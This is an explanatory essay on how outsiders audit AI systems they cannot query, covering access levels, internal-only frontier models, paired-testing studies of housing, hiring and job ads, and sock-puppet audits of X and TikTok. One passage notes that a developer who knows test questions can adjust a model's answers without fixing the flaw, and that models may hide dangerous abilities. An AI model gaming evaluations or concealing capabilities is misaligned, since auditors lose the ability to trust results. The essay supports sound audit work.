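# Evaluating AI Systems That Outsiders Cannot Query Directly

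## What outsiders can learn about a system they cannot query

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination of how the system behaves, usually against a standard such as an anti-discrimination law, a safety requirement or a claim by the developer. In the familiar method, which anyone can try on a public chatbot, the auditor sends the system an input, reads the output, and repeats this until a pattern appears.

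Outsiders cannot query many of the systems that affect people. An employer's software for filtering job applications has no public input box, and neither does a program that scores welfare claims or visa applications. AI companies also use their newest models in-house for weeks or months before anyone else can try them, and they offer some models only to customers they pick. Journalists, academics and regulators can still examine such systems in other ways, but those methods can establish different things than querying does.

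### Levels of access

Query access is the ability to choose a system's inputs and read its outputs. Black-box access is query access with no view of the system's code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its internal states. White-box access gives a view of those internals, including the values the model computes while running. In Cen and Alur's comparison to car testing, an auditor with black-box access can crash the car, and one with the weights can also inspect every part. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds two further kinds. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

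*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that black-, grey- and white-box access are nested, each including the one before it, while outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor can therefore have many documents about a model and still be unable to run it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a level of access below black-box access for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At this level, evaluators get no access before release and have to test the commercial product afterwards, with its usage limits and safety filters in place, so they cannot test a model that is never released.

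### What goes missing without queries

An auditor with query access to a hiring filter that scores CVs could submit a thousand CVs, change only the name on each, submit them again and compare the scores. The auditor could also test unusual CVs unlike any that real applicants have submitted. If the filter sometimes gives the same CV different scores, the auditor could run each CV many times and average the results. An outsider who can only apply for the job gets one reply per application, perhaps weeks later, and can't send the same CV fifty times without the employer noticing.

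Personalised systems make the loss worse, because the input is a person's whole history. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, studied the social network X. Each post that X recommends can change what the user does next, which changes later recommendations. The researchers could not rewind an account and rerun it with a different age, so they created separate accounts with the same programmed behaviour but different declared ages and observed what each received. For each of 14 invented personas, they ran 80 accounts over 24 days, split across four conditions, so a comparison between two ages used about 20 accounts per age.

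An auditor in this position depends more heavily on statistics, and a few terms recur.

Sampling error is the chance difference between a measured rate and the true rate that arises because the auditor sees a limited number of cases. If an employer calls back 10% of a certain kind of applicant, 100 independent test applications will usually bring between 4 and 16 callbacks, so the measured rate will be within about 6 percentage points of the true one. With 10,000 applications, it will usually be within about 0.6 points.

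Confounding occurs when the groups being compared differ in something besides the trait of interest, and that other difference also affects the outcome. For example, older users of a social network may see different posts than younger users because they click on different posts, even if the platform doesn't use their age.

Selection occurs when the cases an auditor sees are not typical of those the auditor wants to know about. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) warns that a volunteer panel with too few members of some group will not reveal discrimination against that group.

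Collecting more cases shrinks sampling error. It does nothing for confounding or selection, and a large dataset can make a biased answer look precise.

### Three routes that remain

Outsiders can study a system by taking the place of someone it acts on. Researchers send matched job applications, or open accounts and browse. They submit what an applicant or user could submit and receive what that person would receive, such as a callback, a price or a feed. This gives them enough control to run paired tests, which remove much of the confounding by sending the same decision-maker two applicants or items that differ in only one trait. But the result reflects the whole decision process. A rejection letter may be due to the software's score, a recruiter's mood or a vacancy that closed the day before, and the tester usually cannot tell which.

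Another is to obtain records of what the system did. The auditor puts nothing into the system and instead demands the records from whoever holds them, for instance under a freedom-of-information law or the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to some of the large platforms' non-public data. The auditor may receive documents or outcome data, which are records of decisions the system made or influenced and, where known, what happened afterwards. For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent is a transcript, the stored record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions during one run, with its written reasoning if the company keeps that. Records can cover far more real cases than any tester could stage, but a study of them is observational because the auditor did not choose the inputs. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) makes the same distinction between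 measuring outcomes as they occur and manipulating a variable to see what changes.

The reliability of an audit depends heavily on the form of the records. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other predicting healthcare coverage. It compared three kinds of data: aggregate statistics, individual records that include the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Even for one of the easiest auditing tasks, estimating whether results differed between groups, common ways of trimming or anonymising individual records could sharply raise error rates. An organisation can therefore hand over data in good faith and still leave the auditor with an unreliable answer.

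The remaining route is compelled evaluation, in which a regulator or court orders a company to test its system or to let someone else test it. The authority may specify test inputs, and it can obtain test results, internal documents or direct access to the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) describes how a regulator with information-gathering powers could make a platform build a custom data interface, and argues that inspectors also need company policies and interviews with staff. Only this route can reliably give an outsider query access, or more, against the company's wishes. It requires that the authority know there is something to inspect and have the power to order the evaluation, which varies from law to law for models used only in-house.

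### A loose use of "black-box"

Researchers often describe sock-puppet audits as black-box studies. In these audits, they run accounts that pose as ordinary users and record what a platform shows them. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, group sock-puppet audits with scraping and observational studies under "black-box methods". *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes the typical black-box audit as one where the auditor can interact with the system only as a regular user would. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include an investigator who arrives after an incident and has only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour to work with.

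Using a chatbot is nearly the same as querying it, so the distinction hardly matters there, but it does matter for a feed or a hiring filter. The study of X's recommender by Morosini and colleagues has "black-box" in its title, yet they state that an auditor in their position cannot re-query the algorithm with modified inputs. They could vary only what a user could vary. A sock-puppet study therefore has no query access in the strict sense.

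### The designs in Sandvig's list

The best-known list of methods for outsiders contains five designs. It comes from Sandvig and colleagues, who wanted to adapt field experiments on housing and job discrimination to internet platforms.

| Design | What the researcher does | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's disclosed algorithm | Companies rarely disclose it; code without its data may not reveal behaviour |
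| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users or collects records of their normal use | Faulty memory; selection; no way to isolate a cause |
| Scraping audit | Sends automated requests and stores the results | Legal risk; no random assignment |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs programs that impersonate users | Deception; legal risk; false data enters the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Cost; testers may still feed in false data |

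They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, largely because American computer-misuse law seemed likely to apply to a script that posed as a user but not to a person paid to do the same clicks. They had little hope for code audits, and a later study by Bekavac and Mayer is a good test of that view. X had voluntarily published much of its recommender code, about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer traced the feed back through the code and found 13 points where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that was missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a 2025 review of 176 audit studies, only one of which had examined source code directly.

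The list reflects its focus on platforms. Four of the five designs rely on what a platform's users or visitors can reach. Some other systems don't offer that access. An applicant whose CV passes through an employer's filter never sees the software, and the public cannot use a model that serves only its developer's staff.

### How much access is enough?

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, mainly because information about how a model was built does not determine how it behaves. Models that share training data, a training procedure or an architecture can still behave differently, so an auditor who has studied all the documentation may be wrong about the system in use. Queries provide evidence about that particular system, including how it would handle situations that have not yet arisen. They are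 also easy to repeat and expose fewer trade secrets than an inspection of the internals.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries are too weak for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. Queries alone also don't let an auditor study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently and can retrain the model slightly to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also note that Google, while lobbying the EU in 2021, claimed that methods such as input/output auditing were always better than direct access to source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

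The two positions overlap more than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not enough in every context, such as when a court needs to know what a developer intended. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much more access auditors should routinely get, because they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary and hard to build a standard audit on.

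An outsider with no query access meets neither standard. This seems to be a real barrier to claims about how a particular model would behave on new inputs, and the argument about training data and paperwork explains why documents do not remove it. But many audits examine a different question, such as whether an employer turned away equally qualified applicants of one race more often. A paired test can answer that without access to the software because it tests the employer's conduct.

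### Restricted and internal-only models

A frontier model can be unavailable to the public in two ways. In restricted deployment, a company offers the model only to selected customers, partners or government bodies. In internal-only deployment, the company uses the model itself and has no outside users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) stresses that internal-only deployment removes the user reports, independent research and press coverage that follow an ordinary release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects to defining internal deployment as exclusively internal, because a model doing sensitive work inside a company may also be sold outside it. That is a fair point about risk, but exclusivity is what matters for access, because even a single outside customer can run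 queries.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, went through both stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. On April 7 the company announced the model and said it would not make it generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) count at least six weeks of internal use before the announcement, compared with roughly six months for GPT-4.

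During those six weeks, ordinary outsiders could not query the model as customers or through a public product. After April 7, the partners could query it, but only for permitted purposes. Anthropic also gave outside testers access, including government organisations, but it chose them itself, as it would choose any embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's).

Anthropic has also restricted access to later versions, though outsiders can learn a little more about them. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is open only to vetted organisations and is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers more broadly with added safeguards. Querying Fable 5.2 can therefore teach an outsider a good deal about Mythos 5.2, but the safeguards intervene on cybersecurity and biology, the areas that led Anthropic to restrict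 Mythos.

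## Paired testing with matched applicants

*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) dates the first paired tests in housing to the 1950s, when American scholars and community groups began sending matched homeseekers to landlords and estate agents. The method needs no query access, so it still works when software makes some or all of the decision.

### The steps

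Whoever runs the test first picks the trait to study and a way to signal it. In person, the signal is appearance and speech, and in a correspondence test, where made-up people apply in writing, it is usually a name. The decision-maker has to notice the signal. For *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) had coders judge each tester's race or ethnicity from name, voice and photograph. Housing agents treated minority testers whom coders could readily identify worse than those who might pass for white, so a faint signal will probably make discrimination look smaller than it is.

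The tester then builds two profiles that are equally good in every other way. Two identical CVs would look suspicious, so for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters randomly assigned schools, past employers and page layouts, independently of race. Any one pair may be slightly uneven, but the differences average out over thousands of pairs. The invented details must also not belong to a real person. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit that ran fictitious CVs through commercial AI systems, describes withdrawing its original files from public access because they contained realistic personal identifiers.

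Researchers should randomise which tester applies first. In the first US national housing study, in 1977, Black testers always went first in rental tests and white testers always went first in sales tests. If a landlord lets a flat between the two visits, the second tester loses out whatever their race. The fixed order would therefore have hidden some discrimination in the rental tests and exaggerated it in the sales tests. Later national studies randomised the order.

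Finally, the tester records the response, using a measure chosen in advance. Kline and colleagues counted any attempt by an employer to reach the applicant within 30 days. In housing tests, the two partners fill in their forms separately, without talking to each other.

A second similar application can reveal the test. Researchers can instead send each decision-maker a single application with a randomly chosen name, but Oh and Yinger note that this needs a larger sample for the same precision. The method also works best when each application has no history, unlike a social network account, which builds one up over time.

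### Reading the results of 400 pairs

Suppose a tester sends 400 pairs of applications, with one applicant from group A and one from group B in each. These numbers are invented:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 180 | 50 |
| A fails | 30 | 140 |

A succeeds 230 times (57.5%) and B 210 times (52.5%), so the net gap is 5 percentage points. The two cells where the outcomes differ give the same figure, (50 − 30) / 400.

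In the other 320 pairs, both applicants got the same answer, perhaps because the employer was calling everyone or had already filled the job. These pairs add equally to both totals, so they don't affect the gap. Only the 80 discordant pairs, where one applicant succeeded and the other failed, provide evidence about which applicant employers preferred.

If the trait made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and A would win about 40 of the 80. The standard deviation of that count is √80 / 2, or about 4.5, so A's 50 wins are about 2.2 standard deviations above what chance predicts. McNemar's statistic is the square of this:

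(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

The result exceeds 3.84, the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 2.5% of the time.

The standard error of the gap is √(80 − 20²/400) / 400, or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. This interval excludes zero but is wide, so the test is fairly good evidence that a gap exists but gives a poor estimate of its size.

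The 320 matching pairs affect the size of the gap but not McNemar's statistic. If the same 80 discordant pairs had come from a total of 4,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 5.0, but the gap would be only half a percentage point.

An analyst who treated the applications as two separate groups of 400 would get an interval from about −1.9 to 11.9, which includes zero. Pairing removes the variation between generous and strict employers. But the paired calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Twenty pairs sent to one landlord mostly measure that landlord's habits, so the analyst has to allow for this.

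### A government housing study

The US housing department has sponsored a national paired-testing study roughly once a decade since 1977. For the 2012 study, Turner and colleagues ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. They sampled recently advertised homes at random and sent two testers, matched on age and gender, to ask about each. One tester was white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian, and both claimed finances that clearly qualified them for the home.

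Agents rarely refused minority testers an appointment, but they mentioned 11.4% fewer available homes to Black renters than to their white partners and showed the Black renters 4.2% fewer. They told Black buyers of 17.0% fewer homes and showed them 17.7% fewer. The differences for Hispanic buyers were not statistically significant.

*Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search* (2013), a summary by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, breaks down one of the rental results by pair. Agents told the white tester about more homes in 27.5% of tests and the Black tester about more in 18.5%, and treated the two equally in 54%. The gross measure is the first figure, and the net measure is the difference between the first two, 9 percentage points.

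Turner and colleagues prefer the net measure because much of the gross measure reflects chance. In their example, a white tester saw a two-bedroom flat and a one-bedroom flat, and a Hispanic partner who arrived two hours later was told that nothing was available. This one pair can't show whether the cause was discrimination or someone else taking the flats in between.

The net measure can instead understate discrimination. If some agents systematically favour minority applicants, perhaps in mostly minority neighbourhoods, the subtraction cancels real discrimination elsewhere. Turner and colleagues therefore call it a lower bound. In rental tests pairing Black and white testers, the share in which only the white tester was told the advertised home was available, minus the share in which only the Black tester was told, fell from 19% in 1977 to zero in 2012.

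The tests covered only the first enquiry, not the application, which is when a landlord would normally run tenant-screening software. Extending them to applications would be difficult, because a made-up renter has no credit or eviction record for the software to look up.

### Heckman's objection

Live testers differ in more than race. One may be more charming or better at asking questions. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that these unmatched traits could be an important source of bias, in an unknown direction. If the white testers in a study happen to be more persuasive, the study will find discrimination that isn't there. Running more paired visits does not help if the same testers make them.

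Yinger replied the same year that the bias was unlikely to be large. Housing agents ask customers about few traits, so fewer relevant traits can go unmatched than in a job interview. The 2000 national study recorded some testers' real income and education, and adjusting for them barely changed the results. Oh and Yinger concede that this does not rule out bias from other traits.

Correspondence tests give stronger evidence than tests with live testers because a computer can randomly assign the name on an application, while no one can randomly assign a tester's race. The rest of the CV is then equally likely to appear under either kind of name. However, correspondence tests are narrower, since they usually measure only the first response to a written application.

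A name might signal social class as well as race. Kline and colleagues checked whether employers' responses varied by first name within the same race and sex, and found no statistically significant variation.

Assigning names at random leaves a subtler version of the problem. Suppose an employer thinks that groups A and B are equally good on average but that A's members vary more. The employer contacts anyone with a good enough chance of meeting a fixed standard. If the testers write CVs that fall short of the standard, the employer is more likely to contact the applicant from A, who has a better chance of meeting it anyway. If the CVs are well above the standard, the employer is more likely to contact the applicant from B, who has less chance of falling below it. The measured gap can therefore change direction with the quality of the CVs. Testers can check for this by sending both strong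 and weak CVs.

This matters less for a legal question than it first seems. Kline and colleagues point out that US law generally forbids treating applicants differently by race, even when the employer is acting on beliefs about productivity. The callback gap is real for the CVs in the test, but it is risky to assume the same gap for applicants with much better or worse CVs.

### Large US employers

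Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent most jobs four pairs of applications, usually a day or two apart. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Earlier studies had often found larger gaps relative to the overall contact rate. The researchers estimate that the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

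The repeated applications let the researchers study individual companies, which most earlier studies could not do, but this is harder than measuring an average. If a company received 1,000 independent applications and answered a quarter of them, the measured gap in response rates would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Pairing narrows that margin, but a 2-point gap at one company could still easily be due to chance. Testing 108 companies separately at the 5% level would also produce about five false alarms even if none discriminated.

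Kline and colleagues therefore limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among flagged companies. At a limit of 5%, they identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected at least 22 of those findings to be correct. They say it is unclear whether such statistics alone would win a discrimination case, but regulators could use them to decide which companies to investigate.

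### Matched job advertisements

Paired testing also works on an advertising platform, where the tester poses as an advertiser and the matched items are ads. The advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform's software decides which members of it see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond.

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran Facebook ads for eleven kinds of job with the same target audience and bidding strategy. They ran the ads at the same time so that all of them faced the same competition from other advertisers. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. Budgets also had to match, because in a separate experiment the audience for identical ads went from over 55% men on very low budgets to under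 45% men on high ones.

Ali and colleagues also tested whether users' reactions were causing the skew. They made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the image data stayed in the file. When the ads were targeted at all US users, those with invisible stereotypically male images still reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with stereotypically female images. Since users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and steering the ads accordingly.

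Skewed delivery is not necessarily discrimination, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. US law allows advertisers to prefer qualified people, and Facebook could have argued that more men than women in the audience were qualified for lumber work.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to rule out that explanation. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications, at employers or in industries with very different shares of women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If the platform considered only qualifications, women should make up about the same share of the people who saw each ad. The researchers ran each pair of ads on three audiences per platform.

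| Job | Mostly male workforce | More women in workforce | Facebook trials with significant skew | LinkedIn trials with significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3, in the opposite direction |

On Facebook, the skew always matched the existing workforce. It shrank but did not disappear when the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of the people most likely to act on the ad, so an advertiser's choice of goal cannot fully explain the skew.

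The people who saw the two ads do not come in pairs, so McNemar's test does not apply. Imana and colleagues compared the shares of women, s₁ and s₂, in the two audiences:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s is the share of women in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant. In one LinkedIn trial, among views where the researchers could infer gender, women made up 233 of 474 (49%) for the Domino's ad and 232 of 426 (54%) for the Instacart ad. The absolute value of Z is about 1.6.

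This is weak evidence that LinkedIn's delivery was fair. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 12 points, so the test could have missed a sizeable skew. LinkedIn did not report gender, so the researchers inferred it by targeting men in some counties and women in others, but LinkedIn hid the county for 31% to 44% of views. The single significant LinkedIn result is unremarkable, because nine independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time.

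If the jobs really are equivalent, matching them rules out qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in interest. Women may have been more likely to click on the Instacart ad. Imana and colleagues argue that a platform may not be allowed to use such predictions for job ads even when they are accurate, but the experiment can't settle that legal question. In 2021 they wrote that Facebook's algorithms may be responsible for unlawful outcomes. That wording fits the evidence better than the later description of the same study in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022), which said it had established that the algorithms were discriminatory.

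The 2022 paper also describes the method's limits. Researchers found the first evidence of biased ad delivery in 2013 but did not have a test that controlled for qualifications until 2021, and much of the work relied on techniques specific to one platform. The 2021 experiments cost nearly $5,000 in ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted paired ads to test the changes Meta made under a legal settlement.

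### Whether the model caused the gap

No recruiter stands between a Facebook ad and the people who see it, so Ali and colleagues could trace the skew to the platform's software. Hiring usually involves people as well. Suppose a software filter passes 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and a recruiter then calls half of those who pass from each group. The callback rates are 30% and 25%. They would be the same if the filter passed half of each group and the recruiter called 60% of the remaining applicants from A and 50% of those from B. A paired test measures a 5-point gap in both cases, and the callbacks don't show whether the software or the recruiter produced it.

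The two stages can also offset each other. If the filter passes 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and the recruiter then selects 50% of the remaining A applicants and 60% of the remaining B applicants, 30% of each group gets through and the test shows no difference. The filter can also influence the recruiter. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites experimental evidence from 2025 that biased recommendations from a language model change the decisions of people reviewing CVs. A recruiter's bias may therefore come from the model.

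Comparing employers that use the same software can help a little. Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little between the outside firms that run companies' hiring websites, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. That conclusion is reasonable, but several vendors' filters could still be adding a similar gap at every company. The researchers also sent their applications before employers could have used today's language models.

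Some recent studies avoid the problem by testing the model alone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) closely follows the design of Kline and colleagues, but has language models evaluate the candidates. It uses 24,024 Black-white pairs, matched to about 6,000 real job postings. With no recruiter involved, any gap in the scores comes from the model and the instructions it received. But this method requires query access, and the result may not apply to an employer that uses another model or different instructions, or whose recruiters often overrule the score.

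Changing only a name can also miss bias that the model would show towards real applicants. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of tests for the software that employers use to sort applications, describes an internal Amazon tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Such a tool could have given equal scores to two CVs that differed only in having a man's or a woman's name, while still marking down real women who listed a women's club or college. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* argues more broadly that a person's race is tied to much else about them, so swapping one signal does not reproduce what real applicants face.

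More observational data would not identify the cause either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a seven-stage public employment system with about 497,000 records. The auditor found disparities by salary, age and combinations of traits, but could not separate the effects of the vendor, the staff, the data and the rest of the process. The same review describes an experiment that isolated one component by randomly assigning 67,056 job applications to different interview arrangements. Among those assigned directly to an AI or a human interviewer, the AI group had a 12% higher rate of job offers, with people making the final decision in both groups. Using that design to find the source of a racial gap would require randomising which applicants the software screens, which an outside tester cannot do without the employer's help.

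## Sock-puppet audits with researcher-run accounts

Social media platforms rank posts partly by what an account has already watched, liked and followed. The feed on a new account is a poor guide to what its owner would see after a month, so researchers running a sock-puppet audit have to build up a history on each account.

That history adds noise, because two accounts that start out identical can diverge by chance. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) compared the videos that TikTok recommended to accounts with the same settings and behaviour. Measured by shared hashtags, two such accounts' feeds were about 10% similar on average, while the videos within a single account's feed were about 20% similar to each other.

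### Setting up the accounts

Each account needs a name, an email address, a birth date and an apparent location. Faking the location can take a lot of work. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) prepared 21 Android phones a week. Each phone was given false GPS coordinates, had its traffic routed through the researchers' own server to match, and was wiped after a week's use. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, avoided faking locations by running its accounts on machines inside the country.

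The researcher then decides how the account will behave. A scripted account follows fixed rules, such as watching a set playlist and then whatever the platform recommends. In some newer studies, a language model reads each post and chooses a response in character.

It helps to check that the platform has picked up each account's intended interests. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to look left- or right-leaning, then requested each account's recommendations without playing the videos, since TikTok might treat a play as a sign of interest. The researchers dropped accounts that still failed after retraining, so their results apply only to accounts that TikTok had successfully personalised.

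The researcher changes one signal the platform can detect, such as the declared age, on some of the accounts to test whether the platform responds to it. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* points out that fake accounts can also carry traits that volunteers might not want to declare, such as a medical history. Software logs every item the platform shows, and the researcher compares the log with a baseline, which may be the unchanged accounts or a feed that the platform doesn't personalise.

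### Same behaviour, different signals

If accounts with different declared ages also behave differently, their behaviour confounds the comparison. In their study of X, Morosini and colleagues avoid this by holding behaviour fixed. They call the rule that turns each post into an action a policy, π, and define their quantity of interest as:

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here s₁ and s₀ are two values of a signal that X can see, such as two birth dates. Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its expected value for an account that follows the policy π. Accounts that follow the same policy will still click on different things if X shows the "older" ones different posts, and those clicks will change later recommendations. Δ includes these knock-on effects.

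The researchers built their 14 personas from US census figures and a Pew Research Center typology that sorts Americans into nine political groups. For each post, the language model GPT-4o received the text and the persona's description. It chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

Each persona had four groups of accounts. One group displayed the persona's own details, and each of the others changed one signal: the birth date, the display name (to suggest a different gender) or the US state of the internet connection. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so it might act out a man's persona on an account with a woman's name.

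The study's headline figure of 1,120 accounts reflects the plan for 20 per group, but verification failures at sign-up left 826 that ran, or about 15 per group. They browsed X from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. Half of their sessions were on the algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the chronological "Following" feed. Together they logged over 200,000 exposures, each a post displayed to one account.

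### The algorithmic feed against the chronological one

The algorithmic feed contained more political, right-leaning, toxic and polarising posts. The second column of figures below is derived from the first column and the relative change.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) |
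| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) |

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but from a low base, so the absolute increase was only 1.5 percentage points. The increase was concentrated among left-leaning personas, whose algorithmic feeds contained 80% more toxic posts than their chronological ones. There was no significant change for right-leaning personas. Right-leaning posts increased by about the same percentage for both groups (22% and 25%). Left-leaning posts fell by 17% for right-leaning personas and barely changed for left-leaning ones.

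These figures measure the effect of switching feeds, which is broader than the effect of ranking. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so its pool of posts is different even before ranking.

The chronological feed is also a less neutral baseline than it sounds. Before the experiment began, GPT-4o chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions, and the agents followed only 13 more accounts in the entire study. Eight of the 14 personas were left-leaning, yet the chronological feed contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. This may be due to X's suggestions, GPT-4o's choices, or the mood on X after Donald Trump's victory.

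*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports a similar tilt in a separate audit, in which Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 sock puppets on X during the same election. They found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from recommendations outside users' own networks. The sock puppets were passive, so GPT-4o's way of engaging with posts is unlikely to explain both results.

### Age, gender and location

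Morosini and colleagues measured each signal's effect by subtracting a post type's share of the chronological feed from its share of the algorithmic feed, then testing whether the signal changed the difference. Pooling all the personas gave 18 estimates, one for each combination of three signals and six post types. The sixth type was posts by authors with many followers.

Only two of the 18 results were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. An older declared age raised the share of toxic content by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the share of polarising content by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Gender had no significant effect.

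The persona-level results suggest that effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average. Of 252 estimates, 26 were significant, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. For all six kinds of post, a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona.

X may use a signal differently depending on the other data it has about an account. But the changes also differed between personas. One went from the 30–49 age bracket to 65 or over, while another went from 30–49 to 18–29. One moved from Louisiana to New York, while another moved within California, which X probably did not detect because the researchers set locations only by state. Some of the variation between personas may therefore come from the study's design. Standard errors based on about 15 accounts per group also tend to be slightly too small, which would add some false positives.

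Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. It is reasonable evidence that the signals matter for some accounts, but only weak evidence about which ones. An auditor who tested only the average would have found almost no effect.

### A scripted audit of TikTok

Ibrahim and colleagues used simpler accounts and tested the effect of watch history itself. Every week for 27 weeks, they opened 21 TikTok accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party. For the next six days, it watched what TikTok recommended. A few accounts in Georgia skipped the first stage and served as a neutral baseline. Three language models labelled the videos by majority vote.

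The study collected over 280,000 recommendations from 323 usable runs. Precision depends more on the number of runs, because the videos in one account's feed are not independent of each other. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Much of that gap came from videos attacking the account's own party, which Democratic accounts saw at a rate of 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

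To test whether popularity explained the skew, the researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would show if it relied only on visible engagement, such as likes and follower counts. None produced a skew as large as the real one. This makes visible popularity an unlikely explanation, but the study can't show whether the skew comes from TikTok's ranking rules, signals that only TikTok can see, or the supply of videos.

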